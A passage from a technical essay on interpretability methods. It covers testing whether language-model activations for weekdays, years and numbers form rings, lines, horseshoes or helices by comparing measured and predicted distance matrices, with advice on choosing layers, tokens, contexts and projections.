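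A plot of the first two components therefore shows a U. There, A is slightly closer to E (1.24) than to D (1.25), as if the sequence had started to turn back towards its beginning. In the full matrix, A and E are the farthest pair, at 1.37, while A and D are 1.32 apart. The plot differs from the full matrix mostly because it leaves out the third component, on which A is 0.59 from E but only 0.08 from D.

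Noise could easily hide the gap between 1.37 and 1.32, but that gap isn't needed to tell the line from a ring. A and E are 1.37 apart in this matrix, while in a ring of five they would be neighbours at distance 1.00.

With more items, the ends of the U can bend inwards. Karkada and colleagues derive the curve in their Proposition 3, for a long list of words whose association fades exponentially and does not wrap around. If x runs from −1 at one end of the list to 1 at the other, the first component is proportional to sin(k₁x) and the second to cos(k₂x), shifted so that its average is zero. The frequency of the first component solves

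k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁)

where σ is the fading range s, measured on the scale of x. When σ is very large, k₁ is close to π/2, and the first component rises almost all the way to the end of the list. As σ shrinks, k₁ approaches π. Since sin π = 0, both ends of the list then slide back towards the middle of the first axis. For σ = 0.2, a tenth of the length of the list, k₁ is about 2.65, and the gap between the ends is 47 per cent of the loop's greatest width. A reader who expected a ring could easily take that for one.

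Statisticians have seen this shape in many kinds of data and call it a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace its discovery to work on putting archaeological finds in order, and note that psychologists call it the Guttman effect. They measured the distance d between two members of the 2005 United States House of Representatives as the share of 669 votes on which the two had disagreed, and converted it to 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places points on a map so that their distances match a given table, and found two horseshoes, one for each party.

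To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues analysed an idealised parliament with members equally spaced on a line from left to right. Exact distances would give back the straight line. Replacing the squared distance with 1 − exp(−d) produces a horseshoe, even though the far left and far right have nothing in common. The matrix of these values is the saturating matrix again, apart from a factor of 2. The fading range here is as long as the whole line, so the ends turn inwards only slightly. In the real plot, too, the most extreme members were slightly in from the tips, towards the centre.

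### The years of the twentieth century

The circles that Engels and colleagues reported in GPT-2 include one for the years 1900 to 1999, even though these years have a clear beginning and end and 1999 has no special link to 1900. Engels and colleagues plotted the pair of components in which a circle is clearest, which is a reasonable way to look for circles but also favours horseshoes.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) rescales each of the same activations to length 1 and plots them in three dimensions. The years form an open curve that bends through all three dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues describe the years as U-shaped, and Engels and colleagues themselves mention an earlier report of a U for the numbers from 0 to 100.

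Modell and colleagues also tested the order of the years without relying on a plot. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through this network from the average position of 1900 to the other years. On a closed ring, the routes would lengthen until about 1950 and then shorten, so their length would have almost no correlation with the year. The rank correlation was 0.97 by Kendall's measure and over 0.99 by Spearman's, which is strong evidence that the curve is open. The test does not show whether the distances are plain or saturating, because the order along the curve would be the same in both cases.

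The co-occurrence theory supports saturation. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two years falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. They had to shift the exponential curve by a constant because distant years appear together less often than chance. This constant cancels in C(0) − C(d). The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open loop in both word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B.

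The loop kept its general shape when the start and end years changed. Changing the range is therefore a practical test for any suspected ring. If the years lay on a real circle, a shorter run of them would form an arc of that circle, whereas a horseshoe forms again with its ends at the new first and last years.

Representations of years differ from the theory's predictions in two ways. The word embeddings have kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the interval between two years no longer determines how often they appear together. In Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single digits, years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations. No line matrix, plain or compressed, predicts this similarity.

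### No order at all

If the fading range s is much shorter than one step, every distance in the saturating matrix is close to √2. This is the equidistant hypothesis, under which the model represents the days as distinct but does not represent their order. Tiblias and colleagues include it under the name "cluster", with distance 0 between two prompts that share a label and 1 between any two that don't.

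When each day contributes one centroid, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are undefined for this hypothesis. All 21 predictions off the diagonal are 1, so every deviation from the average is zero and Pearson's formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Spearman's does too, because all the ranks are tied. Kendall's tau-a is defined but always 0. It is based on the number of pairs of distances ordered the same way in both columns minus the number ordered in opposite ways, and both numbers are 0 when one column is constant.

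Keeping the individual activations instead of averaging them would restore some zeros, for pairs of prompts about the same day, and make it possible to compute a correlation again. A high correlation would show only that activations for the same day lie close together, which is also true of a ring or a line.

A score based on the size of the errors avoids the problem. Tiblias and colleagues use a form of stress, which is the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted distances, divided by the sum of the squared predictions. Lower stress means a better fit. They compute it after projecting the activations into three dimensions, where at most four points can be equally far from each other. Seven equidistant days need six dimensions, so they could never fit perfectly in three, but Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

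Stress can also be computed directly from a measured matrix. For the four invented seasons, with each prediction scaled to fit as well as possible, stress is 0.010 for the ring's chords, 0.038 for its arcs, 0.042 for equal distances and 0.134 for the line that starts in spring. Equal distances, which assume no order, fit far better than that line and almost as well as the arcs.

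## What matrix does a helix predict for digits and larger numbers?

In Gemma 2 2B, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations, and no line predicts this. A ring of period 10 does, but it also puts 3, 13 and 93 on the same point, whereas a helix separates them along its axis.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix to the numbers 0 to 99 in three open language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two of these numbers. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. Most of their analysis concerns GPT-J, whose internal structure is the simplest to interpret.

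### Fitting a helix to GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. They applied it to the activations of 360 consecutive numbers after GPT-J's first layer and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Period 10 matches the last digit, and period 2 matches whether a number is odd or even. The peak at 2 vanished with 361 numbers, probably because 361 is not a whole number of period-2 cycles. They call this sensitivity a limitation and treat the spectrum as preliminary.

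The activations also had a straight component. From 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost in proportion to the number. The trend broke at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

To combine the two patterns, they modelled the activation for a number n as a mixture of nine functions:

n, together with cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

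Each function has its own direction in activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to 100 principal components and found the nine directions by linear regression. They were wary of long periods, but included the period 100 because its component was large and people write numbers in base 10.

A good fit does not show that the model uses the helix. Activation patching tests this by replacing an activation in one run of the model with a value from elsewhere. In this experiment, the model ran on a sum such as a′ + b, with the activation at a′ replaced by the helix's version of the activation for a. The effect is the rise in the logit (the model's raw score) for the answer to a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and taken at the best layer.

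They compared the helix with four alternatives: the full activation for a, its first nine principal components, the rings without the linear term, and a degree-nine polynomial in a. They also repeated the comparison on five other tasks.

| Task | Helix | Rings only | Polynomial | Principal components | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
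| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

On addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation, more than the first nine principal components did. These are a hard comparison because they are the nine directions along which the activations vary most. The helix did worse than they did on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably contain structure that a helix doesn't capture.

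The evidence is weaker for the linear term than for the rings, since dropping the linear term lowers the score on addition only from 7.21 to 6.83. But this comparison understates how much a line could contribute. Between 0 and 99, n and sin(2πn/100) have a correlation of about −0.78, so the ring of period 100 can capture much of the linear trend.

Two controls suggest that the fit isn't just due to having nine adjustable directions. Patching in a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, and a helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers beat the principal components on the other 20 per cent.

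Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that GPT-J adds a and b in a way similar to turning a clock hand by a and then by b, for a total turn of a + b. Attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama.

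GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with a code that includes a ring of period 10. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high. A simulation also suggests that a line alone would not explain GPT-J's accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the number activations (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

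### The distance formula

The helix implies a distance for every pair of numbers. Let a now stand for the slope, the distance that one step adds along the axis, and let r_T be the radius of the ring with period T. Two numbers i and j are a(i − j) apart along the axis. On each ring they are one chord apart, with length 2r_T sin(π|i − j|/T) up to sign. If the axis and the planes of the rings are all at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives

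D² = a²(i − j)² + Σ 4r_T² sin²(π(i − j)/T)

where the sum runs over the periods. Setting every radius to 0 leaves the plain line. Setting the slope to 0 and keeping one period leaves a ring with its chord distances. Period 2 gives only two points, one for even and one for odd numbers, and adds 4r² to the squared distance when i − j is odd.

In GPT-J the directions were mostly at right angles, as the formula assumes, except that the direction of n was similar to that of sin(2πn/100). If g is the inner product of those two directions, the squared distance gains the term

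2g(i − j)(sin(2πi/100) − sin(2πj/100))

This term depends on where the two numbers lie as well as how far apart they are. It is 11.8g for 0 and 10 but zero for 20 and 30, although both pairs are 10 apart. A matrix based only on separation would then miss part of the pattern, even if the activations followed the fitted helix perfectly.

### Ten digits make a single turn

For the digits 0 to 9, we assume one ring of period 10 and radius 1. The table gives the predicted distance for each separation at four slopes.

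| Slope | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.42 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.14 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.77 |

The squared distance between 0 and 9 is 81a² + 0.38, and between 0 and 5 it is 25a² + 4, so 9 is closer to 0 than 5 is only when the slope a is below about 0.254. Below 0.114, the helix ranks all the distances in the same order as the ring, except where the ring has ties. Above 0.287, the ranking is exactly the line's, so a plain line would get a perfect Spearman correlation with data from a helix.

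The hypothesis that digits form a helix makes a testable prediction about which digits are close together only if the researcher also specifies how steep the helix is relative to its radius.

Fixing the slope doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a bent line can have nearly the same distances as the helix. With a slope of 0.3, the helix's matrix has a Pearson correlation of 0.996 over the 45 pairs of digits with the saturating matrix for a fading range of s = 4 steps, so ordinary noise would hide the difference.

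The ten digits are a poor test of a helix because no two of them are a full turn apart. In GPT-J's early activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distance grew roughly linearly for the numbers 0 to 9. For 0 to 99, it grew more slowly than linearly and had a clear period of 10.

### What larger ranges add

The numbers 0 to 19 include ten pairs exactly one turn apart, from 0 and 10 to 9 and 19. For these pairs the ring contributes nothing, so the squared distance is 100a², which gives the slope a. Pairs five apart have a squared distance of 25a² + 4r², which gives the radius r once a is known.

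With a slope of 0.1 and a radius of 1, the distance is 2.06 at five steps, 1.00 at ten and 2.50 at fifteen. The dip at ten distinguishes a helix from a straight or logarithmic line, on which 3 is closer to 8 than to 13.

The dip is easy to miss on a steeper helix. The distance is smaller at ten steps than at nine only if the slope is below 0.142, and smaller at twenty than at nineteen only if the slope is below 0.099. On a helix with a slope of 0.3, the distance never falls. It rises by 0.50 between five and ten steps and by 1.92 between ten and fifteen. A researcher can recover the pattern by subtracting a²(i − j)² from the squared distances, because the remainder repeats every turn.

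The numbers 0 to 99 form 4,950 pairs, of which 450 are a multiple of ten apart. The rings of period 2 and 5 also return to their starting points every ten steps, so they deepen the dips at multiples of ten. The ring of period 5 adds a shallower dip halfway between those dips.

The ring of period 100 remains hard to test because the numbers 0 to 99 don't complete a full turn of it, just as the digits 0 to 9 don't complete a full turn of the ring of period 10. A gentle horseshoe-shaped bend could produce much the same distances. Extending the range past 100 would help only if the model represented three-digit numbers in the same way, and GPT-J apparently doesn't.

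Later work on Llama leaves a similar doubt about long periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which argues that Llama answers calendar questions with base-10 addition, looked for waves in the activations that precede the answer to a sum. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal was also strong at longer periods, but it was spread over many neighbouring ones, and 50 and 100 were again chosen partly because they fit base 10.

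### Separate rings for each digit

A model could also represent the digits of a number separately, with one ring for the units and another for the tens. If u is the units digit and t the tens digit, the prediction is

D² = 4r_u² sin²(π(uᵢ − uⱼ)/10) + 4r_t² sin²(π(tᵢ − tⱼ)/10)

The units ring is the helix's ring of period 10. The tens ring differs from the helix's ring of period 100 because the position on the tens ring stays the same from 10 to 19 and then jumps at 20.

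Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for such rings because of the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in addition. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. A model that handled numbers as positions on a line should mostly miss by small amounts.

Each probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from activations, was trained to map an activation to two coordinates, placing it at the angle assigned to one digit on a circle. After training on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, the base 10 probes recovered every digit of an unseen number in 91 per cent of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent for Mistral 7B. Most other bases stayed below about 20 per cent, though base 5 did better. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number recovered it less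 than 1 per cent of the time.

Levy and Geva then rotated Llama's activations half a circle around one digit's ring, which should add 5 to that digit. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", for example, rotating the tens digit should give 325. The exact result appeared in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance, and about half the results were close to it. The rings therefore have some influence on the output. Since most attempts missed the exact result, the model may also hold the number in another form, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

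Despite these results, the matrix for separate rings may not fit the measured one, because a probe can find a ring in two of 4,096 dimensions even if those two contribute little to the distances.

### Logarithms, jumps and spelling

Distance matrices most strongly support a logarithmic number line. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared it with a linear one on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic matrix and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear matrix.

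This is not evidence against a ring. Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the lines fitted badly, and they never did. The chosen numbers could also hardly have revealed a ring of period 10, because every value from 10 upwards except the number 15 ends in 0, and those 16 values would share one point on the ring.

Probes are less useful for choosing between plain and logarithmic spacing, because a probe is fitted to find a direction that suits its target, and the distances also depend on other directions. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found compressed spacing with principal component analysis, but not with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the number itself. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used a linear probe to recover the logarithms of numbers in Mistral-7B. The probe was almost perfect on artificial prompts (R²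 above 0.998), but did much less well on text from scientific papers (0.51).

Another hypothesis is the logarithmic scale with a gap between 9 and 10, described in the first section. Cacioli fixed the size of the gap at 1 in advance.

Spelling can also matter. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two numbers is the smallest number of digit insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. It is always 1 between any two different single digits, so it predicts the equidistant matrix of the previous section.

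Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, a combination of edit distance and logarithmic distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61 per cent and edit distance alone 21 per cent. Labelling the numbers as strings in the prompt raised the share explained by edit distance to 31 per cent, and labelling them as integers lowered it to 16 per cent.

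Their logarithmic distance is 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. They added 0.0001 to every number so that 0 would have a logarithm. As a result, 0 is almost exactly as far from 1 as from 999, which would distort any test on the ten digits.

The ratings come from answers rather than activations, but probes of Llama-3.1-8B's activations gave similar results. A probe trained to predict logarithmic distance reached a correlation of 0.917, and one trained to predict edit distance reached 0.650.

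A few pairs of numbers are enough to show where the hypotheses disagree. The helix here has one ring of period 10, a radius of 1 and a slope of 0.1, and each digit ring has a radius of 1.

| Pair | Helix | Digit rings | Logarithm | Logarithm with jump | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 14 and 15 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 |
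| 10 and 20 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 and 60 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 10 and 90 | 8.00 | 1.18 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1 |

Comparing 14–15 with 19–20 distinguishes digit rings from a helix because, unlike a helix, digit rings put 19 and 20 farther apart than 14 and 15. Edit distance also puts 19 and 20 farther apart, but it makes 60 and 90 equally far from 10, while digit rings put 90 closer. Of the five, only the logarithm with a jump treats 9–10 as a special case and 19–20 as an ordinary step.

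### One token or several

The way a model splits numbers into tokens determines which of these comparisons a researcher can make. GPT-J has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, Pythia-6.9B for each up to 557 and Llama 3 for each up to 999. In these models, each number from 0 to 99 has its own vector before the first layer, so the vectors for 37 and 47 need not be similar.

Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 use one token per digit, so the activation at the last token of "47" starts out as the vector for "7", as it does for "37". In the first layers, a dip in distance between numbers that differ by a multiple of ten may therefore show only that they end in the same token. If the numbers lie on a ring, 47 should also be closer to 48 than to 42. Levy and Geva left out the earliest layers because a model needs a few layers to combine the tokens of a number.

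The jump at 10 has the same complication. In Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, going from 9 to 10 adds a token as well as a digit. Llama 3 uses one token for each number, so an extra token can't explain a jump in that model.

For long numbers, the last token may not hold enough information. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover every token of a long number from the activation at its last token. In a small Llama model, the token just before the last was recovered with 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back.

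How numbers are split into tokens can also affect whether a model learns the rings. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into blocks of three, a linear probe could read off the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance, and the patterns varied with the training method and the random starting point. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that with several tokens, the model has to compute each block of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000, which it doesn't have to do when the answer is a single token.

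### Sinusoidal codes that models share

Different models seem to represent numbers with similar wave patterns. Štefánik and colleagues compared the vocabulary vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They computed the distances between number tokens in each model and correlated them across models. The correlations were consistently higher for number tokens than for random tokens.

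They also found that all eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, so the agreement looks more precise than it is. The models agreed less for random tokens at that cutoff, though, so the similarity between models is probably real.

Their probe, which describes each number by a set of sine waves, was more than 90 per cent accurate in most of their tests on numbers in ordinary sentences. When they trained it on all but one day or month and tested it on the one left out, it identified six of seven days and eleven of twelve months in every model. It always failed on the first item in the list, even when they reversed the list, so they suspect a flaw in how the probe handles zero. The result is weak evidence for a closed ring, since the probe learns its own frequencies and could also fit part of a wave to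 an open curve.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings. The peaks even appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in text. A Fourier peak at period 10 is therefore poor evidence for a ring of last digits.

When numbers are grouped by last digit, the total strength of the waves that repeat every ten steps depends only on how far apart the ten groups' averages are, not on how widely the numbers scatter within each group. A strong peak can therefore occur even when the groups overlap completely.

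Fu and colleagues found such a case among models that they trained on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer, the type behind most current language models. Yet a linear probe identified the last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance, while it scored 85 on the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn at the original frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance.

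This is a reason to build the distance matrix from a separate centroid for each number, instead of averaging numbers with the same last digit, and to include a matrix of word-frequency differences among the rival matrices. Round numbers are common, so frequency alone can put 20 near 30. But if 13, 17 and 23 are about equally common, frequency puts 13 about as close to 17 as to 23, while a ring of period 10 puts it much closer to 23.

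## From which activations should the measured matrix be built?

Unlike the predicted matrix, which follows from the hypothesis alone, the measured matrix depends on which activations the researcher collects. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found a clear ring at the weekday token. At later tokens, the ring's radius was about a tenth as large, and a classifier could barely identify the day. Researchers who collect activations at different tokens could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

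A reasonable default procedure is this:

1. Collect natural texts that end in a concept's name, and copy each text once for every other concept, changing only the name.
2. Record the activation at the last token of the name, in one or a few layers chosen in advance.
3. Average the activations for each concept, and compute Euclidean distances between the centroids over all dimensions.
4. Repeat the distances in a smaller subspace, found without using the order of the concepts.
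5. Write predicted matrices for other properties of the names, such as spelling, and score them alongside the shapes.

### Token position

By the end of a prompt, a model may have changed how it represents the concept to suit the question. Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts in which three people each did something on a different date, and varied only how the prompt ended. The activations at the date formed a circle. Those at the end of the prompt also formed a circle when the question was who had acted first, but formed separate clusters when it was who had acted in a particular season. For times of day, the activations formed a circle at the time but had no clear structure at the end of the prompt.

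If every prompt asks what day comes two days later, a ring in the activations at the end of the prompt could represent the starting days or the answers. You can't tell which from the distances, because moving every day forward by two leaves a ring's distance matrix unchanged. Asking about all seven intervals for each starting day helps, because each starting day's centroid then averages over all seven answers.

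Using the activation at the concept's own token avoids most of this. Times need some care, because a model may split "19:37" into several tokens, and the last may contain only the minutes. The activation at that last token can still reflect the hour, but the token for "19" is a more direct place to measure it.

### Layer

Using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", Gupta and colleagues recovered the day perfectly at the weekday token from layer 2 onwards. At the position where the answer begins, accuracy did not pass 80 per cent until layer 18. In a similar task, Engels and colleagues found that the models copied the starting day to the final token in layers 15 to 17. A search for a ring at the end of the prompt in layer 5 would probably fail simply because the day had not yet been copied there.

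A middle layer is a sensible default, at least for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues found that the middle layers concentrate information about numbers in a small set of features, while the first and last layers scatter it. Probes trained on one middle layer also worked on others. The last layers also prepare the next word. At the answer position, the seven weekday names together had 74 per cent of the next-word probability, so distances in those layers may partly reflect the words the model is about to write.

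Choosing the layer with the highest score gives the hypothesis as many chances to score well by luck as there are layers. Repeating that choice on every shuffle of the permutation test corrects for this, as it does for the seven ways to cut the week.

### Matched contexts

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the surrounding text moves a weekday's activation. They took 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used 16,879 of them to find the plane of the ring in layer 28 and studied the other 32,799. The scatter of 0.65 ring radii given in the first section comes from these excerpts.

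They then made seven variants of each excerpt, one for each day, with the same preceding words. Subtracting the mean of the seven variants from each one reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. If the text had shifted each day's activation independently, the scatter would have fallen only to about 0.60 radii. Most of the scatter therefore came from a shift that all seven days share.

This is a strong reason to match the prompts. Suppose the activation for day i in context c is roughly

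x(c, i) = u(c) + v(i) + e(c, i)

where u is the effect of the context, v the effect of the day and e whatever remains. If every day appears in the same contexts, u contributes the same average to every centroid and disappears from the distances. If the contexts differ, it does not. One of the excerpts lists business hours and ends in "Monday", while another quotes an industry association's statement and ends in "Thursday". A researcher who averaged unmatched excerpts could mistake a difference between opening hours and news reports for a difference between Monday and Thursday.

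Using more excerpts reduces only the random part of this error. With 20 unmatched excerpts per day, each centroid would be off by about 0.65/√20, or 0.15 radii. Any systematic difference between the days' contexts would remain no matter how many excerpts were used.

The contexts must differ before the name, since later words cannot affect the activation there. Twenty templates that all begin "On Monday" give the same activation at "Monday", so they count as one sample.

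Templates are the easiest way to match contexts, but they may not represent ordinary text well. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found that number probes trained on natural text also worked on arithmetic prompts, while probes trained on arithmetic prompts generalised poorly to natural text. Swapping the names in natural excerpts makes the contexts both varied and matched, but produces some odd sentences.

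### Euclidean and cosine distance

Subtracting the mean from every centroid leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can turn a small cosine distance into a large one. In the toy case from the first section, spring at (1, 1) and autumn at (5, 4) were the closest pair by cosine distance, at 0.006. The mean of the four seasons is (3, 2.5). Subtracting it moves spring to (−2, −1.5) and autumn to (2, 1.5), which are in opposite directions, so their cosine distance becomes 2, the largest possible.

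Before the mean is subtracted, cosine distance depends on the angles between activations, measured from the origin. If the mean is long and perpendicular to the ring's plane, these angles preserve the ring's shape. If the mean lies in that plane, the ring appears edge-on, almost as a line. Monday would then seem closer to Thursday than to Tuesday if it were at the point of the ring nearest to or farthest from the origin.

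Subtracting the mean solves this for a ring but biases the comparison against a line. Suppose the days lie evenly on a line from Monday to Sunday. Thursday is at the mean, so after the subtraction it is a zero vector and has no direction. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all point the same way and are at distance 0 from each other. The days now form two clumps, so the line hypothesis fits poorly even though it is true. Euclidean distance doesn't bias the comparison against either shape, so it is the default here.

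### Distances over all dimensions

Euclidean distance over all dimensions includes differences unrelated to the cycle. When Gupta and colleagues combined clock times with weekdays in their prompts, the largest principal component held 19.5 per cent of the variance and almost entirely reflected the time. The weekday ring lay in the next two components, which together held 25 per cent. Averaging each day's activations over the same clock times removes the differences caused by time.

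Averaging does not remove peculiarities of the names themselves, which can hide a ring just as a displaced weekend can. If Sunday alone moves 2 units perpendicular to the plane of a perfect ring of radius 1, the ring's Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.57, while a line from Monday to Sunday scores 0.65. The line then fits the full matrix better, even though the ring is still there.

Real weekdays seem to be less distorted than this. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids, computed using all dimensions, followed the calendar for every ring they fitted. Since there are 360 possible routes, this is good evidence that the weekdays are in order, but it isn't evidence that they form a ring, because an open curve can pass the same test.

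A researcher can look for a hidden ring by recomputing the distances in fewer dimensions. The first two principal components are a poor choice, because the circles in GPT-2 usually showed best in the second and third. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used a better rule in a study of arithmetic. They kept the directions along which the centroids spread more than in 99% of 1,000 random relabellings. This rule uses the labels to group activations but not to order the groups, so it does not favour a ring over any other shape.

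Seven centroids span at most six dimensions, and keeping all six would leave the distances between them unchanged. The smaller matrix is useful only if the rule discards at least one of the six.

### A fitted projection can always find a ring

Searching for the projection in which the days look most like a ring can mislead, because with seven centroids a ring-like projection nearly always exists.

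Let c₁ to c₇ be the centroids and t₁ to t₇ be any seven points in the plane. If the six differences c₁ − c₇ to c₆ − c₇ are linearly independent, some linear map sends each cᵢ − c₇ to tᵢ − t₇, and adding a shift sends every centroid to its target. Independence is almost certain for seven points placed at random in 4,096 dimensions. The targets could form a ring in calendar order, a ring in alphabetical order or the outline of a house.

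This works even if the model represents no order. If each day has its own axis, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on, all the days are equally far apart. A map whose two rows contain the cosines and sines of seven evenly spaced angles still puts them on a perfect ring, and rearranging its columns puts them on the ring in any other order. The same argument applies to 12 months and 24 hours.

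*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes the general point for vision models. In a simulation, a linear probe could read two hidden quantities almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once the network was about 100 units wide. But the two quantities explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in that network's features, compared with 99 per cent in a suitably trained network.

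They propose measuring this share directly. For days, this means predicting each centroid from the cosine and sine of that day's angle, then calculating how much of the variance between centroids the prediction explains. Averaged over all orders of n items, the share is exactly 2/(n − 1), whatever the centroids are. This average is 33 per cent for days, 18 per cent for months and 9 per cent for hours, while a perfect ring gives 100 per cent. Seven days on a straight line give 66 per cent, so a high share is better evidence against the days having no order than against their lying on a line.

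Reducing the dimensions before fitting the projection gives limited protection against overfitting. Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probe to the top five principal components for this reason. If all five components separate the days, a least-squares fit to a ring with the days in random order would still explain five sixths of the variance in the target positions on average. They used the probe to change the model's answers, so this doesn't undermine their experiment. But a probe fitted at layer 8 of Mistral 7B had almost no effect when they used it at layer 6, while one restricted to the plane from the sparse autoencoder kept its effect. The less restricted probe may have picked up details specific to its layer.

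Testing the projection on held-out prompts does not solve the problem. A new prompt about Monday gives an activation near Monday's centroid, so a map that sends that centroid to its place on the ring sends the new activation close to the same place. The projection would pass this test even for the equidistant days.

Holding out concepts can distinguish a ring from a set of equidistant points. If the days are equidistant and the researcher fits the map with the smallest weights to six of them, the seventh lands a sixth of a radius from the centre, on the side opposite its proper place. If the days form a perfect ring, the seventh lands in its proper place. But holding out concepts leaves few training examples, as Štefánik and colleagues noted for their number probe in 2025. For weekdays there are only six, and the seven possible tests share most of their data.

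Numbers allow a much better test because many of them share a last digit. Fu and colleagues fitted a circular probe for last digits to the vocabulary vectors of the numbers 0 to 999. Its test accuracy was 84 per cent for a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11 per cent, near chance, for one trained on three-digit addition. This test is more informative than a perfect fit to seven weekdays because one of the models clearly fails it.

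Shuffling labels tests different things depending on how the researcher does it. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts breaks the link between activations and days, so it tests only whether the activations carry information about the day. Swapping the labels of whole days, for example by labelling every Monday prompt "Thursday", keeps the groups but changes their order. This tests whether the calendar order fits better than other orders, provided the researcher fits a new projection for every shuffle. For the equidistant days, all orders would fit perfectly, and the test would correctly find no evidence for a ring.

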